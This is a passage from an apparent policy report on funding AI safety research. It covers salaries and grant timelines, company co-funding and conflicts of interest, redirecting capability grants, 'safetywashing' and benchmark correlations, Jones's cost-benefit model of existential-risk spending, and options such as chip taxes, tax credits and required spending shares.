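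IFP budgets a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the normal US government scale. With overheads, each would cost about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's $15 million would pay for only 43 people and no computing power. At that rate, the largest Challenge Fund grant would cover one researcher for about nine months. University staff cost less, but a grant that small still isn't enough to match a company's offer to an experienced engineer. AISI has recruited better than might be expected, with more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

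Governments can be slow to award grants, but they can make small awards quickly when they design the process for it. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025, and AISI's published timetable planned decisions for November, but the public announcement came the following February. The Challenge Fund was designed to be quicker. AISI's *Grants* allows two to four weeks for a first decision, about two for the full application and up to four more for the final decision. The total of up to about ten weeks is not much longer than the six Coefficient Giving took to decide on Resolution, though the Challenge Fund's awards are far smaller.

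Payment can be slow even after the decision to fund, because both AISI funds normally pay monthly in arrears, once a grantee has reported on its progress. A team spending £20,000 a month might need £40,000 in the bank before its first payment arrives. A university can easily cover that, but a new non-profit may not be able to, and it may be the kind of group that wouldn't do the research without a grant. In exceptional cases, AISI can make one payment in advance.

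The Challenge Fund also requires applicants to propose research that would not happen without the money. This condition is sensible but hard to check, since every applicant has a reason to say they meet it. The fund would get better evidence by asking applicants where else they had applied and what those funders had decided.

A doctoral student needs funding for several years, but governments change their plans much more often than that. The US centre has had three names in three years. The Trump administration proposed large cuts at science agencies for 2026, which Congress largely rejected, and then proposed cuts at the NSF and NIST again for 2027 (ASME, *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*). The White House's senior science adviser expects federal research funding to fall overall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI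 in government-backed scientific research*). The $5 billion pledge covered in the same article is for promoting the use of AI in science, not for making AI safe.

Even a proposed cut that Congress later rejects can do damage, because a student choosing a subject in the spring can't wait until the following January to learn whether the grants will continue. Funders could protect researchers by committing a project's full funding at the start.

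### Company money in public programmes

Several public programmes now include money from the companies whose systems the researchers study. The Alignment Project's supporters include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and other funders opened a $10 million call for research on multi-agent safety. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and, according to HM Treasury, up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

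Multi-agent safety is one of the areas that Delaney and colleagues found companies had little reason to study. No company wants to pay alone for a solution that all of them need, so it makes economic sense to share the cost through a joint fund. A public body can organise that fund without favouring one developer. Companies also know which problems they are struggling with, and can give researchers access to models that no government owns.

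OpenAI gives a similar reason for its contribution. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research there, told the UK government that the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions and approaches. Those teams would be most useful when they found that the company was wrong.

That is also when company funding is most awkward. Suppose a grantee discovers that a sponsor's monitoring system misses most attempts at deception. If it publishes the result, the grantee could lose its API credits or its chance of another award, even if nobody at the company threatens it. More likely, researchers would avoid such projects, and it would be hard to tell how often this happened because the papers would never be written.

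The conflict of interest is much more direct for research that judges a sponsor's own safety measures than for the biosecurity lab, which will mostly use AI to detect biological threats. The lab's findings are unlikely to embarrass OpenAI or Anthropic, but it could still come to depend on their models, since work built around two companies' systems would be expensive to move. The credits also cost the companies less than their stated value, if that value is based on what customers would pay.

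The Alignment Project has some protection against sponsors simply choosing their favourite researchers, because AISI runs it, and outside experts and a moderation board assess the proposals. Its advisory board is less separate from the industry, since it includes a research scientist at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Their knowledge is valuable, and an advisory board doesn't necessarily choose the grants, but they should have no say over projects that could embarrass their own companies.

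A government can get most of the benefits of company money without much loss of independence if the company pays the full amount in advance, has no veto over publication and can't withdraw a grantee's access to its models because of an unwelcome result. Continued access is the hardest of these to secure, because the company still owns the models. For research that could seriously damage a sponsor, public money alone is safer. Government funding isn't automatically independent either, as the concerns about CAISI show, so it helps if researchers can turn to several funders with different interests.

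## Can existing capability and basic-science grants be redirected to safety?

A government could pay for more safety research by redirecting money it already spends on AI, or on science in general. The case for doing so starts with the fact that companies already fund capability research heavily. US firms invested about $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, according to CNAS's *Securing America’s AI Future* (2025). *Trust Issues*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, puts the NSF's spending on AI research at nearly $800 million a year, less than 1 percent as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because investment covers far more than research.

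If the NSF stops funding a project to beat the record on an image-recognition test, some company will probably do similar work anyway, so society loses little. The NSF can then spend the money on a problem that no company has a reason to study, without the taxes or borrowing that new funding would require. CNAS likewise wants the government to fund research that companies have no commercial reason to prioritise or publish, but also to keep supporting foundational AI research.

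This argument doesn't apply to every AI grant. Some grants pay for using existing AI methods in another field, such as testing a theory in climatology on rainfall data. Companies are unlikely to replace those grants if they end. Redirecting grants for capability work that is close to a product would lose the least research, because companies would probably fund that work themselves.

### Four ways to move the money

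A government could reserve a share of its AI research budget for safety. The FAS memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) says US agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance without a new law. Its priorities are unexpected behaviour in larger models, the security of AI hardware and model weights, and the risks of many AI agents interacting. Kraprayoon would still prefer dedicated money from Congress, because work funded from existing budgets would start smaller. Some researchers want a third of all AI research budgets to go to safety.

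Another option is to make safety a criterion in every review. The NSF already judges applications partly on their "broader impacts", or benefits to society. FAS suggests that the NSF could ask every applicant for an AI grant to explain how the project would make AI more trustworthy, and tell reviewers to favour projects that would. This would reach the whole AI budget at almost no cost. However, of all the proposals, this is the one applicants could most easily satisfy by writing a good paragraph instead of changing their research.

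Agencies could instead issue new calls for safety research and pay for them from existing budgets. FAS recommends calls on specific problems, which would grow into a significant fraction of the NSF's AI spending. Kraprayoon adds prizes and fast grants, which the NSF can already award. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) proposes a larger but narrower plan. Existing federal bodies would coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on neuro-symbolic AI for uses where a failure could hurt people. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic, and the plan depends heavily on this one approach. The NSF would also spend $80 million to $100 million on a new institute. The $1.5 billion comes to $300 million a year, more than a third of FAS's figure for the NSF's AI spending, so several agencies would have to contribute.

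The most ambitious option is the Global Alignment Fund proposed in Fox (2025), *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, to which 11 countries with AI safety institutes would contribute 1 percent of government research spending. Fox estimates that this would raise worldwide spending on alignment almost tenfold, from less than $400 million a year. Fox leaves the details open, so governments could use new money. If they redirected existing research funding instead, other fields would lose nearly $4 billion a year in total.

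### How much AI grant money already goes to safety?

FAS tried to estimate what share of the NSF's AI grants supported trustworthy AI, a broader category than safety. Its researchers searched the NSF computer science directorate's awards from fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and found about 1,000 a year. They randomly sampled 100 from each year, read the titles and abstracts, removed those that had little to do with AI, and sorted the rest by main purpose.

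| Main purpose | Share of AI grant money |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% |
| Interpretability | About 2% |
| Fairness | About 2% |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |
| All four together | Roughly 10 to 15% in most years |

Including projects that had one of these only as a secondary aim raised the total to about 18 percent. The NSF's trustworthy AI programmes accounted for only about $20 million a year, or 2.5 percent of its AI spending, so most of this work was funded through general calls.

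The estimates are rough. If all grants were the same size, 2 percent of the sample would be ten awards at most, so a few large grants could easily change the result. "Robustness" also included work such as improving how image classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures, which may have little relevance to today's language models.

There seems to be no newer count. The *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) from NSTC, the White House council that coordinates federal science, lists safety and security as one of nine research strategies. But its spending summary only separates projects mainly about AI from projects that involve AI and are mainly about something else.

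If an agency promised to reserve 10 percent of its AI budget for "trustworthy AI", it could probably keep the promise by counting the awards it already makes. A reserved share therefore needs a narrow definition of what counts and a baseline of current spending, so that the agency has to add 10 percentage points to the share it spends now.

### The 2026 US science budget

The US government is already redirecting science funding on a large scale, but towards using AI in research. Kovac reports that the $5 billion pledged in July 2026 for AI in science will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal science funding is set to fall. The money will fund research awards, datasets and facilities. One percent of it would be $50 million, as much as the NSF's dedicated trustworthy AI programmes spent in two and a half years. Researchers who use AI to design drugs or run laboratories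 need it to be reliable, so spending a small share on safety would fit the pledge's purpose.

The total for 2027 is still uncertain. Senate appropriators, unlike the House, have proposed modest increases for the NSF and NASA science, and the deadline for a decision is 11 December (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

Even money that Congress approves may not reach researchers. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the NSF withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget. If a fixed share of a budget were reserved for safety, withholding of this kind could reduce it too. Ten percent of $1 billion is $100 million, but if the agency withheld a fifth of all its funding across the board, safety researchers would get $80 million.

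### What does it cost to change a scientist's topic?

Funders can redirect grant money more easily than they can redirect researchers. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measures how much money it takes to get medical researchers to change topics. Most NIH applicants choose their own topics, but the agency also issues targeted calls, each setting aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children.

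Myers compared the text of each call with scientists' earlier publications, using a formula that gives extra weight to rare shared topics. Myers then looked at which scientists applied and, allowing for likely competition, estimated how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic.

To change direction by one standard deviation, a scientist needed four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year according to the abstract of an early version of the paper in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small change. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, also in monkeys, would be about one standard deviation less similar.

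*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019) estimates that scientists would expect about $4 million to change their research by 30 percent, far more than any common NIH grant provides, although changes of that size happen often. Myers also compared scientists who won grants through a call for proposals on a specific topic with applicants whose proposals were equally good but who faced tighter NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their work moved closer to the call's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

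These figures measure what it takes to persuade a scientist, and the extra money still pays for research. Myers found that targeted calls may even have been worth their higher cost, because they seemed to attract more productive scientists. That could matter a great deal, since *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates from a national survey that productivity varies enormously between researchers, and that dividing the current research budget more efficiently could be worth billions of dollars.

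AI researchers can probably change topic more cheaply than biologists. A biologist may need new laboratory equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000, whereas someone who trains image models can study their inner workings with much the same chips and software. Moving to a more abstract subject, such as agent foundations, would be harder. Nobody seems to have measured what it costs AI researchers to change topic.

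A funder can avoid much of the expense of redirecting researchers by supporting people who have not specialised yet. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) concludes from Myers's results that changing direction is expensive once a career has begun, so new doctoral students are an obvious group to fund. Myers also notes that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change the focus of their laboratories. Funding an established machine learning researcher for a year to learn a safety topic would be a cheap experiment.

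### Relabelling and "safetywashing"

Many researchers would find it easier to redescribe their work than to change it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They name grant applications as one source of the problem, because researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when a funder wants safety. They didn't measure how often this happens, but they tested whether the usual measures of safety would expose it.

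They combined 12 capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models. Then they ranked the models by that score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to look less safe.

| Subject of the benchmark | Correlation with capability |
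|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5 percent with each other, so the first three benchmarks in the table behave much like extra capability tests. A company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, so a grant committee that judged projects by such scores could fund capability research without noticing.

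A project can be safety research even if the metric it uses correlates highly with capability. Ren and colleagues discuss the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models it has a 95.5 percent correlation with plain accuracy, but it can still be a fair way to compare two methods on the same model. Grant recipients could therefore report results for one model with and without their method. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such a norm voluntarily, and prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability. However, a funder can make the comparison a condition of the grant.

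Later work supports the warning but makes the remedy look harder. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether the actions were safe. On its main measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. The link to capability also depended on the measure. The correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 for accuracy in recognising safe records. The second figure was 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models, which is a reason to be cautious about exact correlations from small samples.

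Low correlation with capability isn't enough to show that a benchmark measures safety. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Accuracy on one popular test of bias correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. A committee that asked applicants to improve "a recognised safety benchmark" would be asking for very different things depending on which benchmark the applicants chose.

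*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety depends on the harm a system could do and on how people use it. GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2 simply because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. A single safety score is therefore a poor basis for awarding grants. Reviewers would do better to ask which harm a project would prevent, and whether the problem would remain if models became more capable.

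### When a method improves both

Some research is both safety and capability research. Training from human feedback is an example, because the people who rate the answers prefer competent answers as well as safe ones. The two human-preference benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used had correlations of 79 and 62 percent with capability. A higher preference score is therefore weak evidence of a safety benefit, though feedback training may still have one.

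An advantage of the overlap is that developers will readily adopt a safety method that also improves their products. But for the same reason, they will usually pay to develop it themselves. Better use of human feedback was already the largest topic in the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues reviewed. Spending a reserved share of grants on that topic would meet any reasonable definition of safety research but add little to what companies already do.

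Scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise models that know more than they do, is a harder case because it could be essential for safety but might also be a good way to train more capable models. Ren and colleagues found correlations with capability of 78 and 89 percent on two datasets common in this research, and concluded that current tests don't isolate the safety benefit. Whether a company would have paid for the work is a better test for public funding than whether the work has any effect on capability. A public funder could therefore still support the parts that companies neglect, such as finding out when a supervision method gives people false confidence.

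### Who would lose?

Scientists in other fields have good reason to worry when a new priority is added to a fixed budget. In 2022 the NSF set up a directorate for technology and innovation, and later that year Congress authorised a large increase in the agency's funding. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that the NSF's research account was about $7.2 billion in both 2024 and 2026, while the new directorate's budget rose by 46 percent. The six older research directorates lost a combined $860 million. Social science fell by 40 percent and biology by 27 percent, even though Congress had said that no directorate should fall by more than 5 percent. The new directorate's gain accounts for only about a third of the losses, but the case shows that a promise to protect other fields may not hold.

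Taking money only from AI capability grants avoids most of this problem. The argument that companies will do the work anyway doesn't apply to ecology or pure mathematics, so moving money from those fields needs a much stronger case that safety research is worth more than the research it replaces.

Redirecting capability grants might also mean that universities train fewer AI researchers and companies face less independent scrutiny. FAS notes that university laboratories did much of the early AI research, mostly with federal funding, and that this research attracted later private investment. But a student can learn machine learning just as well on a safety project. Testing companies' claims is itself safety research, so a well-designed transfer could increase scrutiny. Cutting shared computing clusters, which safety researchers also use, or theory with no obvious application would do more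 harm. FAS counted clusters as capability spending, so an agency that cut everything in that category would hurt the researchers it wanted to help.

Finding qualified reviewers is a practical problem. Someone who has spent a career on computer vision may not be able to tell a good interpretability proposal from a fashionable one. Adding a safety criterion to every review would require hundreds of panels to make that judgement, while a separate call would need only one good panel. NIH convenes a special review group for each of its targeted calls, and a former head of its mental health institute said the calls help high-risk work that might do badly in ordinary review. Kraprayoon proposes recruiting researchers for fixed terms to run fast grants in AI security. Qualified reviewers are scarce, and many would have conflicts of interest because they know the applicants, but finding a few dozen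 is easier than finding several hundred.

Kovac reports that a proposed US rule would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which research gets federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected, but the White House science adviser says awards will still depend on merit. Under such a rule, if a share of funding were reserved for "safety", an administration could redefine the term to suit its own priorities.

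### Moving 10 percent of a $1 billion budget

Suppose a government moves $100 million of a $1 billion AI research budget to safety. All the percentages here are invented:

| Step | New safety research |
|---|---|
| The agency moves the money | $100 million |
| 40 percent goes to capability projects with a new label | $60 million |
| Researchers spend a quarter of the rest on learning a new field | $45 million |
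| Companies or charities would have funded a fifth of that anyway | $36 million |

Just over a third of the money produces safety research that would not otherwise have happened. But because the relabelled projects continue, the government gives up only $60 million of capability research. If companies would have done 70 percent of that work themselves, society loses only $18 million of capability research and gains $36 million of safety research.

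With the same leaks, $100 million of new money would also buy $36 million of safety research. The relabelled projects would add $12 million of capability research that companies would not have done, so the net cost would be $88 million. In this example, new money therefore costs almost five times as much as redirection.

Relabelling and switching costs reduce the benefit of redirecting grants in different ways. If 80 percent of the $100 million went to relabelled projects, the gain in safety research would fall to $12 million and the loss of capability research to $6 million. The ratio of gain to loss would stay the same, but the public may believe that the whole $100 million is making AI safer.

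High switching costs reduce the amount of safety research that the transferred money buys. Suppose researchers needed four times the usual funding to change topic, as in Myers's estimate for a one-standard-deviation change, and the extra money bought nothing useful. The $60 million would then buy only $15 million of safety research, or $12 million after subtracting what others would have funded. Society would still lose $18 million of capability research, so the transfer would be worthwhile only if a dollar of safety research was worth at least 1.5 times as much as a dollar of capability research. This is a pessimistic case, since the extra money would normally pay for some research.

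The government could make the shift less disruptive by moving the money gradually. If grants last four years and the agency pays for them year by year, only about $250 million is free for new awards each year. Moving the full $100 million at once would take 40 percent of that and push many established researchers to change topic quickly. Reserving 10 percent of new awards for safety would move $25 million in the first year and reach $100 million in the fourth, when the first new doctoral students would be close to finishing.

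## How much public spending is justified, and who should pay for it?

Whether a government redirects old grants or pays for new ones, it has to decide how much safety research to buy. In principle, it should keep adding money until the last dollar buys just a dollar's worth of risk reduction. Governments already have a value for the lives at risk, but applying this rule also takes an estimate of how much research reduces the danger, and nobody has a good one.

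US agencies usually value preventing one death at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Such figures are based on what people will pay to avoid a small risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

### Jones's calculation

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to the risk that AI kills everyone:

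1. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person.
2. That is more than a year of US economic output, which is about $86,000 a person.
3. If the danger lies somewhere in the next two decades, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or a little over 5 percent of GDP.

Removing the whole risk would be worth at most this much to people alive today, leaving out future generations. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much. Jones compares it with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in economic activity because of a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

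Jones then builds a model in which money removes only part of the risk. A typical American gives up some consumption every year for ten years and faces a smaller chance of dying at the end. If X is the total spent, measured in years of GDP, the paper's formula for the remaining risk comes to

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^X]

- **δ₀** (delta) is the risk if nobody spends anything. Jones starts with 1 percent.
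- **φ** (phi) is the share of that risk that money can remove at all. Jones starts with half.
- **ξ** (xi) is how much of the removable risk one full year's GDP would remove. Jones again starts with half.

The best level of spending is the one at which giving up another dollar of consumption costs people as much as the extra safety is worth to them. Jones's results vary widely:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
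|---|---|
| Starting values | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |
| Initial risk of 0.1% | 0% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of values. The average answer was 8.1 percent of GDP, and about two-thirds gave at least 1 percent, which for the US is more than $310 billion a year. A third gave zero, because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

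### A problem with the units

The model's answers look too high by Jones's own standard. With the starting values, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $136,000 a person and lowers the risk of death from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000.

The equations in the March 2025 version seem to mix two units. They express spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of income, so the model counts only a tenth of what the spending costs.

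If the units match, the starting values justify no spending. Justifying 15.8 percent of GDP would require an initial risk of 10 percent, and justifying 8.3 percent would require a risk of 5 percent. By a rough calculation, more than three-quarters of the simulations would justify no spending, instead of a third.

This doesn't affect the simpler argument that removing a 1 percent risk would be worth $100,000 a person, but it makes the case for spending several percent of GDP depend much more on how large the risk is and how well the money works. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those estimates, together with Jones's other starting values, would still justify spending a very large amount. If the risk is only 1 percent, the money would have to work much better than Jones assumes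 to justify spending that much.

### Lashkari's objections

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the paper "admirably bold" but questions most of its inputs. He points out that Covid was clearly killing people and the cost of fighting it was well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Climate change might be a better comparison. Its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete, yet the United States spends only about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on mitigating and preventing it.

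Lashkari also doubts the survey. People are bad at judging small probabilities, their answers depend on how a question is framed, and critics have complained that the organisers approached the subject from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. These are good reasons not to treat 5 percent as a measurement, but they don't show that the true figure is lower, and a government still has to act on some estimate.

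A planner who doesn't know the odds might prepare for the worst plausible case, which would usually mean spending more. But Jones's model assumes a single level of spending set in advance, whereas society will learn about the danger as it adopts AI. A government can start with a smaller programme and expand it if the research works or the danger looks greater.

Of Lashkari's objections, the most important for research grants is that safety spending may be inseparable from decisions about how fast to develop AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development.

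### Research grants are only part of mitigation

Jones's "mitigation" covers anything that lowers the risk, which would include better computer security or defences against engineered diseases. The 4 percent of GDP in the Covid comparison was mostly output that people gave up by staying at home, and research was a tiny part of the response. The nearest equivalent for AI would be giving up some of its benefits by developing or using it more slowly.

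*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) puts worldwide spending on AI safety at just over $100 million in 2024, and infers from Jones's figures that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. This overlooks the distinction between mitigation and research grants. Even if the figures for mitigation were right, there is no reason to think that research grants could use that much money.

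The UK's Alignment Project received about 800 applications and gave its winners an average of roughly £450,000. Funding all 800 at that average would have cost about £360 million. More money would attract more and larger applications, but only as fast as new researchers could enter the field. A programme of $1 billion a year would pay for about 2,900 researchers at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 each. It could spend much more on computing power, but would still need researchers to design the experiments.

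### What would a $10 billion programme have to achieve?

Nobody knows how much a research programme would lower the risk, so it is easier to calculate how much it would have to lower it to justify its cost. RAND published a report in October 2025 on what must be true for efforts to prevent or respond to AI risks to justify their costs. In a later study, which Society Speaks (2026) summarises, RAND applied break-even analysis to a major national investment in trustworthy AI research, under a range of assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

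A simple version of the calculation, for a one-off programme of $10 billion, goes like this:

1. The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, or $3,400 trillion.
2. Lowering the chance of everyone's death by 1 in a million is worth a millionth of that, or $3.4 billion.
3. The programme therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance by about 3 in a million.

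The programme costs about $29 a person. To be justified, it has to save 1,000 lives on average, because a road safety scheme would prevent that many deaths for the same money.

If the research had only a 1 percent chance of succeeding, success would have to lower the risk by about 3 in 10,000. If the risk started at 1 percent, that would mean removing about 3 percent of it, which doesn't seem an unreasonable hope for a major advance in alignment.

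The programme would have to do better if some of its effect were lost. Suppose that only 36 percent of the money paid for research that would not otherwise have happened, as in the earlier example of redirected grants, and that developers offset a third of the safety gain by going faster. The research would then need to be good enough to lower the risk by about 12 in a million before these losses.

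Preventing smaller accidents would make it easier for the programme to break even. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes earlier RAND scenarios in which AI incidents well short of a catastrophe cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. If the programme prevented five accidents that would have cost $1 billion each, it would need to lower the risk of extinction by only about 1.5 in a million to break even.

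Under Jones's starting values, $10 billion would lower the risk by about 1 in a million, too little to justify the spending. The reduction is this small because, under those values, spending a full year of US GDP removes only half of the removable risk. But in that formula, the first billion is hardly more useful than the thousandth. Research probably doesn't work like that, since a sensible funder starts with the best projects.

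For the same reason, a programme can break even overall and still be too large. Suppose the best $2 billion of projects would lower the risk by 4 in a million and the other $8 billion by only 0.8 in a million:

| Spending | Value of the lower risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| First $2 billion | $13.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Other $8 billion | $2.7 billion | −$5.3 billion |
| Whole programme | $16.3 billion | $6.3 billion |

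The government would do better to stop at $2 billion and spend the rest on something else, such as making safety rules enforceable. It can't measure these tiny changes in risk directly, but it can watch for signs that good projects are running out, such as applications getting weaker or salaries rising without the number of researchers increasing.

The break-even figure is so low that almost any plausible benefit would justify the spending. This is also a weakness, because no evaluation could distinguish a programme that lowered the risk by 3 in a million from one that did nothing, or from one that raised it by the same amount because developers trusted a method that didn't work. The calculation supports spending billions on research that experts have good reason to expect will help, but it doesn't identify that research.

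### Who bears the cost?

A government can pay for safety research from taxes, or require AI companies to pay. The party that hands over the money may not be the one that ends up poorer, since companies can pass costs on to customers:

| Source of money | Who pays first | Who may bear the cost in the end | Effect on small AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | None beyond their ordinary taxes |
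| Tax on AI chips | Chip buyers or sellers | Chipmakers, developers or their customers | Dearer computing power |
| Tax credit for safety research | Companies and taxpayers | Shareholders and taxpayers | Little help to firms without profits |
| Required safety spending | Developers | Shareholders or customers | Heavy if each firm has to do its own research |
| Insurance mutual | Member companies | Shareholders or customers | Cheap access to shared research, but premiums to pay |

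General taxation is the simplest way to pay for a public good. Nearly everyone benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, and a broad tax can raise a few billion dollars with little effect on any particular industry. The objection is that it is unfair for the public to pay to reduce a danger that companies create and profit from. This objection is stronger for a developer's own monitoring than for basic research, which any future developer can use.

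Government funding also has to be renewed in each year's budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argues that the federal government can provide funding that philanthropy can't, since private donations have been limited in size and scope. But the US agencies' recent budgets have been unstable.

### Taxing chips or AI companies

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems, and spend the revenue on safety research. If companies bought a hypothetical $500 billion of AI chips a year, a 2 percent tax would raise up to $10 billion.

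The seller bears most of a chip tax if factories can't make more chips and buyers are already paying as much as they are willing to. If supply can expand, more of the tax falls on developers and their customers.

A chip tax might also reduce risk by slowing developers down, but it could increase risk because safety research needs chips too. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. A low tax would probably have little effect on risk, so it is easier to judge simply as a source of money.

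A small firm would pay the same rate of tax on chips as a large one but may find it harder to raise the cash. The tax would also apply to university laboratories and companies that use chips for harmless purposes. Governments could exempt each buyer's first few million dollars of chips, or refund the tax on computing power used for published safety research.

Some US politicians have proposed taxing AI companies directly. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, describes a bill that would put a one-time tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. That threshold would spare most start-ups. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports on a House bill that would tax either companies' revenue or tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The first bill would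 create a public wealth fund and the second would help people if AI caused mass unemployment, but neither is meant to fund safety research.

Safety research could receive a fixed share of the revenue from a tax on AI. Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* lists safety research among the possible uses and compares the idea to the US gasoline tax, which pays for highways. Earmarking would protect the money from some budget fights. But the revenue would rise and fall with the AI industry, while researchers need steady funding. A tax set at a sensible rate might also raise too much or too little for research. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that taxing income from capital more like income from work would probably do more for public finances than a narrow tax on AI.

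### Paying companies to do more

Tax policy can also reward safety research. Eyal and Arbel (2025) argue in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* that it could become a powerful tool for developing safer AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a 25 percent tax credit for AI security research and responsible development (Axios, 2025). To qualify, a company would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year and publish its findings.

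The publication rule is good because it lets rivals and newcomers use the results. The spending rule is weaker, because a company that was going to raise its spending from 20 to 26 anyway would qualify for the credit. If the credit applied to all 26, taxpayers would pay 6.5 for no extra research.

The tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover research in eight areas, including alignment, interpretability, data privacy and governance. Because the list is so broad, companies could earn much of the credit on work they already do for commercial reasons. A start-up with no profits may owe no tax, so it would gain little unless the government paid the credit in cash.

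### Requiring companies to spend a share of their budgets

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan, who reports the proposal, also cites Anthropic figures showing that safety took about 6 percent of the company's research computing power in one week of 2026. Reaching a third would require a more than fivefold increase in that share, though one week at one company is limited evidence. A third of the NSF's AI spending, which is nearly $800 million a year, would be about $265 million.

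Requiring AI companies to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety research makes the companies that create the risk pay to reduce it, and the funding grows as they do. However, a fixed share could fall short of the point where another dollar stops being worthwhile, or go past it. A company could also meet much of the target by relabelling capability research as safety research, or spend the money on secret work that mainly improves its own products.

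The rule would be most wasteful for small firms. A start-up with a $3 million research budget would have to spend $1 million on safety, far too little to develop the $20 million set of tests in the earlier example. Twenty such firms working separately might produce 20 poor substitutes, when together they could pay for the tests. A better rule would let small firms pay into a common fund, or count the cost of adopting published methods toward the requirement.

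### Should customers or capability research give up computing power?

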